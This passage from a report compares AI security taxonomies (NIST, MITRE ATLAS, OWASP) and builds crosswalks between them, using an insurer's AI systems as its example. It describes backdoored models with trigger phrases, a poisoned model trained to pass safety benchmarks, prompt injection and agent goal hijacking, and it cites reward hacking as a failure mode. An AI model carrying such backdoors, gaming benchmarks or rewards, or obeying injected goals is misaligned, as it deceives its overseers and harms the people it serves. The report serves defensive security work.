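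The two lists describe different risks from the same payment tool. Excessive Agency is a design fault in which the developer gave the model too many functions, too many permissions or too much independence. Tool Misuse occurs when someone exploits the tool. An engineer can look for Excessive Agency before release, but Tool Misuse may appear only in the logs of a running system.

Several of the agentic entries can be steps in one attack. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first top 10 for agentic AI* describes a hijacked goal that leads to misuse of a tool, then to cascading failures, which people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. Straiker sells agent security, but the example is realistic, and it resembles an ATLAS sequence more than a list of ten separate risks. Such an attack is also harder to count, because the insurer could record it once, under the first entry, or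 four times.

### The AI Exchange

The AI Exchange sorts threats by the route an attacker takes. It has three groups:

- *Input threats* reach the model through the inputs it normally accepts. They include evasion, prompt injection and model extraction by queries. OWASP used to call this group "threats through use".
- *Development-time threats* affect the engineering environment and the supply chain. They include data poisoning and stolen training data.
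- *Runtime conventional security threats* affect the running system by other routes, such as a break-in at the server that holds the model.

Unlike the three-stage scheme, the Exchange combines the supply chain with development and splits production in two. The split is useful because input threats and break-ins need different defences. The insurer can lock an intruder out of its server, but it can't simply lock out a forger who sends a retouched receipt, because the forger uses the same upload page as every honest customer.

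Model theft illustrates the division. OWASP's table of contents for the Exchange's 2025 text lists three entries for it: theft through use, theft from the development environment, and direct theft from the running system. A competitor could copy the receipt classifier by sending thousands of queries, getting into an engineer's storage account, or breaking into the live server. Limiting queries helps only against the first. The Machine Learning Top 10 has one entry for model theft, and the defences it lists mostly concern access to stored files.

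The Exchange defines each threat and describes its effects. For evasion, OWASP's *2. Threats through use* lists effects including failed fraud detection, damage to a company's reputation and legal liability. The threats link to controls with fixed names, which OWASP writes in capitals after a hash sign. Other documents can cite these names, much as they cite ATLAS's technique numbers.

| Threat | Controls | Meaning |
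|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | #DATA QUALITY CONTROL, #MORE TRAIN DATA, #POISON ROBUST MODEL and others | Find or dilute bad examples, or train a model that they affect less |
| Tampering with the running model | #RUNTIME MODEL INTEGRITY, #RUNTIME MODEL IO INTEGRITY | Protect the model, its inputs and its outputs from changes |
| Theft of the running model | #RUNTIME MODEL CONFIDENTIALITY, #MODEL OBFUSCATION | Restrict access to the model and make a stolen copy harder to use |
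| Harmful code in the model's output | #ENCODE MODEL OUTPUT | Make other programs treat the output as plain text |
| Leak of input data | #MODEL INPUT CONFIDENTIALITY | Protect what users send |
| Leak of retrieved documents | #AUGMENTATION DATA CONFIDENTIALITY | Restrict access to the documents and their index |
| Changes to retrieved documents | #AUGMENTATION DATA INTEGRITY | Prevent unauthorised edits |

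The links let a team check that it has considered at least one defence for each threat, though a named control may work poorly on a particular system. OWASP also notes how fully existing security standards cover some of the controls. If the insurer already follows one of these standards, it can see which measures it has and which are new.

The Exchange probably has more influence through formal standards than through its own readers, because companies that never read it may still have to meet requirements its contributors helped to write. OWASP itself reports that the Exchange shaped ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on AI security, and the draft security standard for the EU's AI Act, which is the responsibility of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. It also reports that the project's contributors have worked on ISO/IEC 27091, which covers privacy. In March 2025 the Exchange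 became an OWASP "flagship" project, the organisation's highest status.

Anyone can propose changes to the Exchange through a public code repository, and the text changes continuously. This keeps it up to date but makes it harder to cite. In the 2025 text, the third group was called "runtime application security threats", and harmful code in a model's output was called "insecure output handling". Both names have since changed. A team that copies the Exchange's categories into its own records should note the date it copied them.

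The Exchange doesn't rank its threats, but the insurer can set its own priorities using the guidance on risk analysis in the overview. Although this takes more work than accepting OWASP's order, it lets the insurer consider facts that a vote can't reflect, such as the size of the payments the assistant can make.

### Supply chain risk in each document

All of these documents cover supply-chain attacks, but they don't mean the same thing by the term.

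| Document | Where it appears | What it emphasises |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Learning Top 10, draft 0.3 | ML06 | Altered libraries and models, and the data that come with them |
| LLM Top 10, 2023 | LLM05 | Outside software, models and data |
| LLM Top 10, 2025 | LLM03 | The same, plus adapters, merged models, licences and suppliers' terms |
| LLM Top 10, 2026 | LLM04 | Also misplaced trust in models and other files |
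| Agentic Top 10 | ASI04 | Outside agents, tools, plugins, registries and update channels |
| AI Exchange | Development-time threats | The supply chain as a route for poisoned models and other attacks |

The machine-learning entry was originally called "Corrupted Packages", according to Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (2023). Draft 0.3 has a wider name and definition, but most of its seven defences, such as checking digital signatures and reviewing code, are still about software packages. In its only scenario, an attacker alters a common library, such as NumPy, and uploads it to a public store. One of the tools it recommends, PEP 476, is a proposal about web certificates and doesn't check packages.

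The draft entry later changed considerably but kept its number. The later version, which survives in a Japanese translation, *ML06:2023 ML サプライチェーン攻撃 (ML Supply Chain Attacks)*, covers model hubs and the platforms engineers use to train and deploy models. It advises teams to keep those platforms' control panels off the open internet.

The LLM entry grew in a similar way. In 2023 OWASP recommended a software bill of materials, which is a signed inventory of a product's components, but acknowledged in *LLM05* that these inventories didn't yet cover models or datasets. By 2025 it described inventories for AI as an emerging area that developers should evaluate.

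OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* lists nine kinds of risk and ten mitigations. The risks include malicious adapters (add-on weights), which can compromise a sound model, and services that convert models between file formats, which attackers can use to insert code. Another risk is that a supplier changes its terms so that it can train on customers' data unless they opt out. A signature or a malware scan wouldn't reveal this change.

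One of the entry's scenarios fits the insurer closely. An attacker fine-tunes a popular open model to do insurance work well, removes important safety features and adds behaviour that only specific triggers set off. The attacker also trains the model to score highly on safety benchmarks and publishes it on Hugging Face, where the insurer downloads it because it trusts the scores.

This model would fall under different entries in OWASP's documents. On the current LLM list it could be Supply Chain (LLM04) or Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05). OWASP acknowledged this overlap in 2025 and explained that the supply-chain entry covers the suppliers' side. On the machine-learning list it could be ML06, ML07 or ML10. Microsoft's summary of ASI04 mentions third-party tools and agents but not models. The Exchange has the most exact entry, "supply-chain model poisoning", and separate entries for poisoned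 data and for tampering inside the developer's own environment.

The result is the opposite for a fake database tool that the assistant connects to while running. ASI04 describes this problem exactly, but the machine-learning entry was written for libraries that engineers install, and the Exchange's development-time group fits poorly.

The documents differ more in how they name risks than in what they recommend. The machine-learning and LLM entries both recommend choosing trustworthy sources, verifying signatures and keeping components up to date. The Exchange has broader controls, with #SUPPLY CHAIN MANAGE for what comes from outside and #DEV SECURITY for the environment where engineers work on it. The insurer could apply all of these to a downloaded model without first deciding which entry covers it. It would need the exact entry only later, when counting incidents or comparing its records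 with another company's.

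## Translating one set of categories into another

The travel insurer will rarely be able to use only one scheme. Its testers may report findings by ATLAS technique, its auditor may ask about OWASP's list, and a supplier may describe its defences in NIST's terms. A *crosswalk* is a table showing how the categories of one scheme correspond to those of another. With a good crosswalk, the insurer can reuse its testers' findings to answer the auditor without classifying them again.

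### How to build a crosswalk

NIST has a method for translating one set of categories into another, although the method wasn't designed for AI. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477), Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) explain how to link other security documents to NIST's own publications. They expect the method to work for other security material too.

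The mapper first writes down who will use the crosswalk and why, what kinds of things it links, which direction it runs and how complete it will be. One sentence can be enough. The insurer might write, "Our testers need to know which OWASP entries cover a finding that has a NIST number." That sentence rules out controls and sets the direction, from NIST to OWASP. Scarfone and colleagues say that people often skip this step, which leaves later users to guess what the links mean.

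The mapper also has to choose a level of detail. NIST's 2025 index has 23 numbered attacks, so comparing each with the ten entries on OWASP's LLM list takes 230 decisions. Comparing them with the 101 techniques in ATLAS's May 2026 release would take 2,323, not counting sub-techniques. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships. This is good advice for AI threats because so many attacks can lead to others. An injected prompt can cause a leak, a false payment or a stalled server, and a crosswalk that linked prompt injection to every possible result would be accurate but useless.

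It helps to map a sample first and have other experts review it before doing the rest. The mapper should also give a reason for each link so that others can check it. Scarfone and colleagues suggest looking at the pairs in reverse as well, even if the crosswalk will run in only one direction. If the insurer started from NIST's numbers, it would miss OWASP's Improper Output Handling (LLM10), because none of them maps to it, but it would notice the gap if it started from OWASP's list.

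### Five relations between categories

The most precise links in NIST's method come from set theory. In the table below, categories A and B each stand for the set of attacks they cover.

| Relation | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | A = B | NIST's evasion (.022) and OWASP's Input Manipulation Attack (ML01) both mean altering an input so that the model gets it wrong |
| Subset | A ⊂ B | NIST's indirect prompt injection (.015) is part of OWASP's Prompt Injection (LLM01), which also covers the direct form |
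| Superset | A ⊃ B | OWASP's Unbounded Consumption (LLM06) includes NIST's energy-latency attacks (.014), along with other threats |
| Intersecting | A and B overlap, but neither contains the other | NIST's model extraction (.031) and LLM06 both cover copying a model with huge numbers of queries, but some extraction needs few queries, and LLM06 also covers overload |
| Unrelated | A ∩ B = ∅ | NIST's membership inference (.033) and OWASP's Improper Output Handling (LLM10) have no attacks in common |

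The mapper also has to state whether they are comparing wording, meaning or effect. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two NIST frameworks that have almost the same sentence about managing credentials, but one uses "users" and the other "individuals". The sentences intersect in wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

The name and example in OWASP's draft entry on membership inference (ML04) match NIST's .033, but the entry's definition is wrong. A mapper who compared definitions would therefore have to reject the link, while one who compared examples would accept it.

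Many crosswalks record only that two categories are "related". Scarfone and colleagues use the term "concept crosswalk" only for this kind, though others use the term more loosely. They accept such links as pointers to further reading, or as a first draft when a team has little time, but warn that users must still read both documents to learn what a link means.

Suppose the insurer's crosswalk lists model extraction as "related to" LLM06. A tester who tried and failed to copy the model might then mark LLM06 as finished, although nobody had checked whether a single email could run up a huge bill. If the crosswalk had used "intersects with" instead, the tester would have known that part of LLM06 was still untested.

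The type of relation also determines whether links can be chained. If A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. Other combinations don't allow this kind of inference. Direct prompt injection (.018) and indirect prompt injection (.015) are both subsets of LLM01, but NIST treats them as separate attacks. Software that followed two "related to" links would connect them. Two intersections in a row don't establish a relation either, so a team that has a NIST-to-OWASP crosswalk and an OWASP-to-ATLAS crosswalk can't safely join them to get one from NIST to ATLAS.

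Set relations work best when most pairs are equal or one contains the other, as with two versions of the same standard. They are less suitable for linking threats to controls, since a control isn't a kind of threat. Scarfone and colleagues have a separate relation, "supports", for when one item helps achieve another, and they let the mapper specify whether the supporting item is one option among several, a necessary part or a prerequisite. They acknowledge that their method has no ready-made way to link parts of a particular technology to threats and countermeasures. A team that wanted to do this for the insurer's search index would have to define its own relation.

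### Twelve threats in four schemes

The crosswalk below matches twelve threats to the closest categories in each scheme. The stage is where the threat enters. NIST's numbers come from the March 2025 edition, where each begins with "NISTAML". The OWASP entries come from the LLM list of August 2026 (LLM), the agentic list of December 2025 (ASI) and draft 0.3 of the machine-learning list (ML).

The ATLAS numbers are from late 2025, so anyone copying that column should check it against the latest monthly release. The table also gives names so that changes are easier to spot.

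The last column compares the meaning of the first NIST category in the row with that of the first OWASP entry, regardless of whether either scheme limits its category to one type of AI system. "Blank" means the scheme has no category that fits.

| Threat | Stage | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP | Relation of NIST to OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Development, or supply chain if the data come from outside | .013 Data Poisoning | AML.T0020 Poison Training Data | LLM05, ML02 | Subset |
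| Backdoored downloaded model | Supply chain | .051 Model Poisoning | AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise; AML.T0018 Manipulate AI Model | LLM04, LLM05, ML07, ML10 | Subset |
| Malicious code in a model file | Supply chain | Blank | AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise; AML.T0011 User Execution | LLM04, ML06 | Blank |
| Compromised library | Supply chain | Blank | AML.T0010 AI Supply Chain Compromise | LLM04, ML06, ASI04 | Blank |
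| Evasion | Production | .022 Evasion; .025 Black-box Evasion | AML.T0015 Evade AI Model | ML01 (LLM list: blank) | Equal |
| Direct prompt injection | Production | .018 Prompt Injection | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | LLM01, ASI01 | Subset |
| Indirect prompt injection | Production | .015 Indirect Prompt Injection | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection | LLM01, ASI01 | Subset |
| Model extraction | Production | .031 Model Extraction | AML.T0024 Exfiltration via AI Inference API | LLM06, ML05 | Intersecting |
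| Training-data leakage | Production | .038 Data Extraction; .033 Membership Inference; .032 Reconstruction | AML.T0024 Exfiltration via AI Inference API; AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage | LLM02, ML03, ML04 | Subset |
| Weights stolen by ordinary intrusion | Development or production | Blank | AML.T0025 Exfiltration via Cyber Means | ML05 (LLM list: blank) | Blank |
| Resource exhaustion | Production | .014 Energy-latency; .015 or .018 if a prompt causes it | AML.T0029 Denial of AI Service; AML.T0034 Cost Harvesting | LLM06 | Subset |
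| Agent tool abuse | Production | .039 Compromising Connected Resources (leaks only) | AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation | ASI02, LLM03 | Intersecting |

Several of these relations are judgement calls. For example, data poisoning counts as a subset of LLM05 because OWASP's entry also covers tampered weights and poisoned documents in a search index, but someone who saw LLM05 mainly as a training problem might call the two equal.

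NIST's three blanks all fall under ordinary software security, which its taxonomy deliberately leaves to other standards, so a blank is not evidence that a threat is rare or harmless. The insurer could look up the theft of its weights in ATLAS and trace the break-in that led to it in ATT&CK. But a test plan taken from NIST's index alone would not include a check of who can download the weights.

Nine of the twelve threats have a NIST number, and in six of those cases the NIST category is a subset of the OWASP entry. Translating from NIST to OWASP is therefore usually easy, but the reverse requires extra information about the attack.

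The ATLAS column is harder to compare because a technique is one step in an attack. A threat may need two techniques, and one technique can appear in several threats. AML.T0010, for example, appears in three rows of the table. Calling a step "equal" to a whole attack would be misleading, even where the names match.

Names can also mislead, and a mapper might wrongly choose NIST's "Compromising connected resources" for a false payment. The Art of Service's *Cross-Framework Mapping* reports a similar mistake in the company's own links between security standards. C5, a German cloud standard, has a criterion called "Access to cloud customer data". It requires the cloud provider to notify customers within 72 hours when someone accesses their data, but doesn't restrict access. The company had linked it to rules in eight other frameworks that do. Counting links would not have exposed the error,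 because every rule had a link.

### One attack with fourteen labels

Suppose the insurer builds another assistant, to answer customers' questions. The insurer downloads an open language model, fine-tunes it on old support tickets and connects it to a search index of company documents.

An attacker further trains a popular open model to print every retrieved passage whenever a question contains a certain odd phrase, then uploads it under a similar name. An insurer fine-tunes this model for its website, but the backdoor survives. Months later, the attacker types the phrase into the website, and the reply includes part of another customer's file, which the search index should never have returned.

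| Scheme | Categories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | Supply chain, where the attack enters; production, where it does harm | 2 |
| NIST | Model Poisoning through the supply chain (.051); Backdoor Poisoning (.023); Data Extraction (.038) | 3 |
| ATLAS | Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018); Publish Poisoned Models (AML.T0058); AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010); Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043), for the phrase; LLM Data Leakage (AML.T0057) | 5 |
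| OWASP's LLM list | Supply Chain (LLM04); Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05); Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02); Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM09) | 4 |

All fourteen labels are defensible, because they describe different things: where the model came from, how the attacker changed it, what leaked, and which flaw in the index let it leak. Prompt injection seems like the wrong label, because the phrase the attacker typed isn't an instruction and would do nothing to an untampered model. Another analyst might still add it because the phrase made the model misbehave, and an investigator who had only the chat logs might well choose it.

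The support tickets don't get a label, because they played no part in the attack. They do create a separate threat, since the model might memorise a ticket and later repeat a customer's phone number. That leak would also count as .038 and LLM02, but incidents with the same label can need different repairs. The insurer would fix the leak by removing personal details from the tickets, while the backdoor requires a different model.

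The number of labels also affects statistics. If the insurer counts incidents by OWASP entry, this single attack appears four times. If it allows only one label per incident, it would probably choose LLM04, and anyone who later searched the records for leaks would miss the case. It would do better to keep one record with several labels and count records to find the number of attacks.

### From NIST to OWASP and back

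Suppose the insurer's investigator sends only the three NIST numbers to an auditor who works with OWASP's list. The auditor translates them into OWASP entries and sends those to a second investigator, who translates them back into NIST numbers. The last column below uses NIST's list for generative AI and leaves out .037, "Training data attacks", whose meaning differs between the index and the text.

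| Original NIST number | OWASP entry | NIST numbers on the way back |
|---|---|---|
| .051 Model Poisoning | LLM04, LLM05 | .013, .023, .024, .051 |
| .023 Backdoor Poisoning | LLM05 | .013, .023, .024, .051 |
| .038 Data Extraction | LLM02 | .033, .036, .038, .039 |

The list of three numbers has grown to eight. It still includes the original three, but the second investigator cannot distinguish them from the other five, which include targeted poisoning (.024) and membership inference (.033). This result follows from the subset relations, because an OWASP entry that contains one NIST category may also contain several others.

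The auditor loses the LLM09 label, which a direct classification of the attack included for the index that ignored access rights, because no NIST number maps to it. The auditor would learn about the bad model and the leak but not about the faulty index, which could expose the same files after the insurer replaced the model. This is probably the worse loss, because nothing in the translated record shows that a label is missing, whereas an investigator can see that eight candidates are too many.

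A better crosswalk couldn't prevent either loss, because the information isn't in the labels. The insurer should keep its original classification with a short description of the attack, and treat any translation as a copy made for a particular reader.

Translating between two editions of the same list can cause similar problems. OWASP's 2023 list had an entry for insecure plugins. Respan, which sells tools for testing AI agents, maps that entry to two current ones, Excessive Agency (what a tool may do) and Supply Chain (where it came from). Someone therefore has to reread a 2023 finding labelled only "insecure plugin" before moving it to the 2026 list.

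### How far to trust published mappings

The most encouraging result is in Sotiropoulos's 2024 book, which compares its threat library with NIST's taxonomy and OWASP's AI Exchange. He found the comparison fairly straightforward. Most of his entries matched NIST's one to one, including data poisoning, backdoors, evasion, model extraction and prompt injection.

That may overstate how well independent schemes agree. Sotiropoulos left out many of NIST's subcategories, which removes most of the cases where one entry would match several. A one-to-one match also doesn't mean that two categories are equivalent, since one can be much broader than the other. He also used the January 2024 edition. In the 2025 index, model poisoning alone has three numbers, so a single entry for it in his library would now match all three.

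Cisco has published a table that links individual threats to OWASP and ATLAS categories. It pairs prompt injection with "LLM01:2025" and AML.T0051, which is still a good match. It pairs data poisoning with "LLM04", without a year. LLM04 is Supply Chain in OWASP's current list, so a reader who looks up the number today will reach the wrong entry. The table also prints the ATLAS number for data poisoning as "AML:T0020" instead of AML.T0020, so software searching for the exact number would miss it. Both problems are trivial for a person who reads the names, but they matter if the insurer loads the table into a program.

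Chang and colleagues, also at Cisco, compare whole frameworks instead of individual categories. They rate ATLAS, NIST's taxonomy, OWASP, a group of industry frameworks and their own on seven aspects of coverage. Cisco's framework gets "yes" on all seven, while no other gets more than one. The report, dated December 2025, gives ATLAS a "no" for groups of agents and tools, although MITRE had added 14 techniques and sub-techniques for agents that autumn. The ratings are a poor substitute for a crosswalk, because companies often grade their own products generously and the insurer can't tell from a "partial" which of its threats are missing.

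OWASP has done the most work on official mappings. It says its 2026 LLM list links its risks to NIST's frameworks, ATLAS, its own agentic list and CWE, a catalogue of software weaknesses. SC Media counts nine outside frameworks. NIST has several relevant documents, and according to Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026*, the list's appendix covers the AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile, which help organisations manage risk, but not the taxonomy of attacks. If so, a tester can't use the appendix to find the OWASP entry for .018. The article gets some of OWASP's entry numbers wrong, so this point needs checking against the appendix itself.

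A month later, OWASP released the much larger *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), which links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, among them ATLAS, ISO standards and the EU's AI Act. The project is open source, so users can propose corrections, which is helpful for a resource with 1,275 combinations of vulnerability and framework.

The crosswalk is mainly meant to show which controls address a risk. The insurer could use it to find which legal requirements apply to an assistant that leaks files. It is less suitable for translating incident records, because a control that helps against a threat isn't another name for that threat. The links are also harder to interpret because the frameworks differ in kind. ATLAS is mainly a catalogue of attack techniques, whereas the AI Act is a law. Scarfone and colleagues warn that combining several types of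 item in one mapping can confuse users, and they prefer a separate mapping for each purpose.

OWASP also has a narrower crosswalk between its agentic list and AIUC-1, a set of requirements for AI agents. OWASP describes it as bidirectional, so a company can start from either a risk or a requirement. Most of MITRE's links are between its own catalogues, from ATLAS to ATT&CK.

Volunteers have filled some of the gaps. *Framework Mapping and Comparison*, an unofficial website, links 30 OWASP entries to ATLAS techniques and gives a reason for each link, as Scarfone and colleagues recommend. It links prompt injection to AML.T0051, as Cisco does, but also to AML.T0043, which covers crafting adversarial data. The second link is reasonable if the attacker has to develop the prompt first, but a reader who wants a single ATLAS technique won't know which of the two mappings to follow.

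Another site, *Framework Mappings*, sorts research papers by ATLAS number and is less reliable. It gives a technique number to Resource Development, which is a tactic. It lists PoisonedRAG under "Poison Training Data", although that attack plants documents in a search index and doesn't change the training data. It also lists a paper on removing a model's safety training under "Backdoor ML Model", an older name for AML.T0018, although the paper involves no hidden trigger. As in the C5 case, each paper shares a subject with its category but doesn't fit the definition.

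NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* collects mappings between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and other resources, but a listing on NIST's official website isn't proof of a mapping's quality. NIST requires each mapping to represent the NIST framework accurately. It doesn't endorse the other resource or vouch that either document fully covers the other.

### Would two mappers agree?

Judging a crosswalk's reliability requires knowing whether a second team would produce the same one. It is still unclear how often trained people would agree on the links between AI threat schemes. Differences between published mappings suggest that they would agree on the obvious pairs, such as prompt injection, and less often on anything that spans several categories.

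Medicine has more experience with this problem. SNOMED International, which maintains a vocabulary for health records, advises mappers to set quality measures in advance, such as an accuracy threshold or a level of agreement between reviewers. It also advises them to record who made and reviewed each map, and to check a representative sample against the original data instead of other people's codes. For AI threats, the equivalent check would compare links with the schemes' definitions and with descriptions of real attacks. Comparing one crosswalk with another could confirm a mistake that both had copied.

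Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is, because most pairs of categories are unrelated. Suppose two analysts each judge 100 pairs. Each marks ten as related, but they choose the same pair only five times. They still agree on 90 pairs, because both leave 85 unmarked. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Each analyst marks a tenth of the pairs, so *p*ₑ = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is then 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The analysts would probably agree less if they also had to choose between "subset" and "intersecting".

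Language models could do much of the tedious work because they can read thousands of pairs of definitions quickly. IBM's *Preparing taxonomy mappings* describes a tool that links a new list of AI risks to the lists in IBM's collection. Users can write the links by hand or have the software help, an option IBM labels experimental. IBM strongly recommends reviewing the links carefully either way.

Agreement between several models would be weak evidence that a link is right, because they may have learned from the same published crosswalks, including ones with outdated entry numbers. A fairer test would give people and models the full definitions from editions identified by date, with the entry numbers removed, and ask each to choose a relation and explain it. The insurer could run a small version with two of its analysts and the twelve threats above, and discuss every row where the analysts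 disagree before using the crosswalk for anything important.

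## What the schemes disagree about

Two analysts may classify the same attack differently because of a misread definition, or because the schemes themselves differ on what a category is for and which events belong in it. Four of these differences between schemes directly affect an organisation's records: where the supply chain fits, whether ordinary hacking counts, whether there has to be an attacker, and what several common words mean.

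### Where the supply chain fits

A scheme based on stages treats the supply chain as a place where some threats enter. NIST lists supply-chain attacks as a class alongside the classes defined by the attacker's objectives, ATLAS treats the supply chain as a way into a system, and OWASP treats it as a risk for developers to reduce.

Treating the supply chain as a separate stage is useful because it gives the travel insurer's buyers their own list. NIST's reason is more technical. Vassilev and colleagues point out that scanning a model file for known software flaws can address some supply-chain risks but won't reveal a backdoor in the weights. Finding one requires newer methods, such as studying the model's internal workings, so it makes sense to group the attacks that need them.

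ATLAS's approach fits the way attackers work. Its definition, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, covers attackers who get in by compromising hardware, data, AI software or a model, including those who need further access to finish the attack. With the backdoored language model, for example, the attacker still has to send the insurer an email containing the trigger phrase. OWASP wants developers to think about everything that could go wrong with a supplier, so its entry also covers licences and terms of service.

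ATLAS deals with "rug pulls" better than a scheme that treats the supply chain as a stage. In a rug pull, an attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it and then sends out a malicious update. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* explains that this works because people often examine a component most closely when they first consider using it. If the insurer thinks of the supply chain as the first stage of a project, it may check a tool carefully in January and accept the malicious version in June without checking it.

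The choice also changes the statistics. The table below shows how six invented incidents at the insurer would count. The answers are estimates, and another analyst might change one or two.

| Incident | Supply-chain stage | NIST's supply-chain branch | ATLAS's AI Supply Chain Compromise | OWASP's Supply Chain (LLM04) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer installs a library that steals passwords | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
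| A downloaded language model contains a backdoor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public dataset was poisoned before the insurer downloaded it | Yes | In the text, but not the index | Yes | Yes |
| An update makes one of the assistant's tools malicious | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A supplier changes its terms and trains on the insurer's data | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A cloud provider's employee copies the classifier from a rented processor | Yes | No | No | No |
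| **Total** | **6** | **1 or 2** | **4** | **5** |

If the insurer switched from stages to NIST's index, its count of supply-chain incidents would fall from six to one, but it would be no safer. The same problem affects comparisons between companies. A bank that reports two incidents under NIST's scheme may have had more trouble with suppliers than an insurer that reports five under OWASP's.

Counting ATLAS technique numbers instead of incidents would raise the total from four to at least six. The bad library could also count as a "malicious package", which MITRE D3FEND's *Malicious Package* lists separately, and the bad tool could also count as a rug pull.

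No evidence could show whether the supply chain is a stage or a risk, because each classification suits a different job. The insurer can avoid the counting problem by adding a separate yes-or-no field to every incident record for whether something from a supplier let the attacker in or caused the harm. It can then use any scheme for the other labels. Evidence could show whether buyers catch more bad components when supply-chain threats have their own heading. A large company could test this by giving half its purchasing teams a list sorted by stage and the other half the same threats in a different order, then sending both groups some deliberately flawed components.

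### Whether ordinary hacking counts

Suppose an intruder uses a stolen password to get into the server that runs the receipt classifier. She might mine cryptocurrency on the server, copy the classifier's weights, or study those weights to design a forgery that the classifier will accept.

ATLAS can include the forgery, the theft from a server and the cryptocurrency mining because the target is an AI system, and its ShadowRay case included mining. OWASP's AI Exchange would exclude the mining because it includes ordinary break-ins only when the result is specific to AI. NIST's taxonomy would include only the forgery because only that attack exploits how the model makes predictions. Schemes based on stages vary, but they usually include theft from a server because someone has to prevent it.

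The argument for NIST's narrow scope is that other taxonomies already cover break-ins and that attacks on models need a different response. ExecutiveGov reports two examples from NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents: tools that monitor networks and user accounts may not detect a prompt injection, and disconnecting one computer may not stop a hijacked agent that has access to several online services. Security teams already know how to respond to a stolen password, so a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning can focus on the attacks they don't know how to handle.

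The argument against this is that attackers combine the two kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues accept much of this, citing studies of real vulnerabilities which suggest that a company should consider its data, models, software, networks and storage together. NIST's slides for the May workshop also list compromised cloud servers and AI processors among attacks on AI systems. These positions are compatible because the taxonomy organises research on one family of attacks, while an incident plan has to cover any kind of incident.

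MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July release, gives each technique a "platform" label. Searching technical publications for clues about a target is labelled "Enterprise", while collecting public models and datasets is labelled for predictive, generative and agentic AI. The labels are a practical compromise because an analyst could use them to separate general techniques from AI-specific ones without deleting either.

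*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, instead sorts 11 kinds of attack by whether they break the usual technical rules about access. Seven do not, including evasion, data poisoning, membership inference and model extraction. In each of these, the attacker sends queries or data as a legitimate user would. The four that do are a provider recovering its customer's training data, an attack on a model while the customer downloads it, a provider planting a backdoor, and an exploit of ordinary software flaws.

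This line may be more useful to the insurer's lawyers than NIST's, because laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access. A forger who uploads a retouched receipt through the normal claims page may have committed fraud without breaking into anything. The two lines don't match, although people could easily confuse them. A provider's backdoor breaks the access rules, but NIST still counts it as an AI attack because it also exploits how models learn.

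An experiment could show how much the scope matters. One team would use its normal cybersecurity checklist and NIST's index to look for weaknesses in the insurer's system, and another would use ATLAS or the AI Exchange. If both teams found the same problems, NIST's narrow scope would not be a disadvantage. If the first team missed problems at the boundary, such as an unprotected store of models, a combined list would be worth its extra length.

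### Whether there has to be an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues leave out unintentional failures, such as a model that is simply inaccurate, but several OWASP entries include failures that need no attacker. For example, the insurer's assistant could misread a policy (Misinformation) or keep approving claims outside its limits (Rogue Agents).

It makes sense to treat attacks separately because attackers look for the worst case. Suppose the receipt classifier accepts one in every 1,000 ordinary forgeries, which the insurer might find acceptable. But a forger who discovers a way of retouching receipts that fools the classifier can reuse it, so nearly all of that forger's receipts may get through. The insurer can learn little about this risk from the average error rate, so it would need to hire people to attack the classifier.

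Siva Kumar and colleagues listed six failures without an attacker alongside 11 attacks. They wanted developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers to share one vocabulary, and thought that separating failures by cause would help policymakers decide which existing laws apply.

| Failure | Meaning | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A system trained with rewards scores well without doing what its makers wanted | The assistant gets rewards for closing claims quickly, so it closes them unread |
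| Side effects | A system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal | The assistant clears its queue by sending staff thousands of needless referrals |
| Distributional shifts | A system can't adapt when conditions change | Receipts from a new country confuse the classifier |
| Natural adversarial examples | An input that nobody altered fools the model | A genuine but unusual receipt looks forged |
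| Common corruption | The model can't handle tilted, zoomed or noisy images | A customer's photograph is blurred |
| Incomplete testing | Developers didn't test under realistic conditions | The insurer tested only clean scans |

Some of these failures look just like attacks. Criminals have blurred images to get past a phishing detector, so a blurred receipt might come from a forger or from a customer with a shaky hand. The insurer's classifier makes the same mistake either way, and training it on blurred photographs might help in both cases.

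Siva Kumar and colleagues tested an early version of their list with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, and revised it in response. Microsoft then gave its engineers a threat model for machine-learning systems and its incident responders a standard way to classify vulnerabilities. This is better evidence of practical use than most schemes have. However, the threat model and the classification both seem to deal mainly with attacks, so they don't show that listing accidents in the same document helped.

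Others have kept the same division. Slides by In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, draw on a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents. The slides list unauthorised decisions, discrimination, user error and data drift as unintentional, and backdoors, poisoning and model extraction as intentional.

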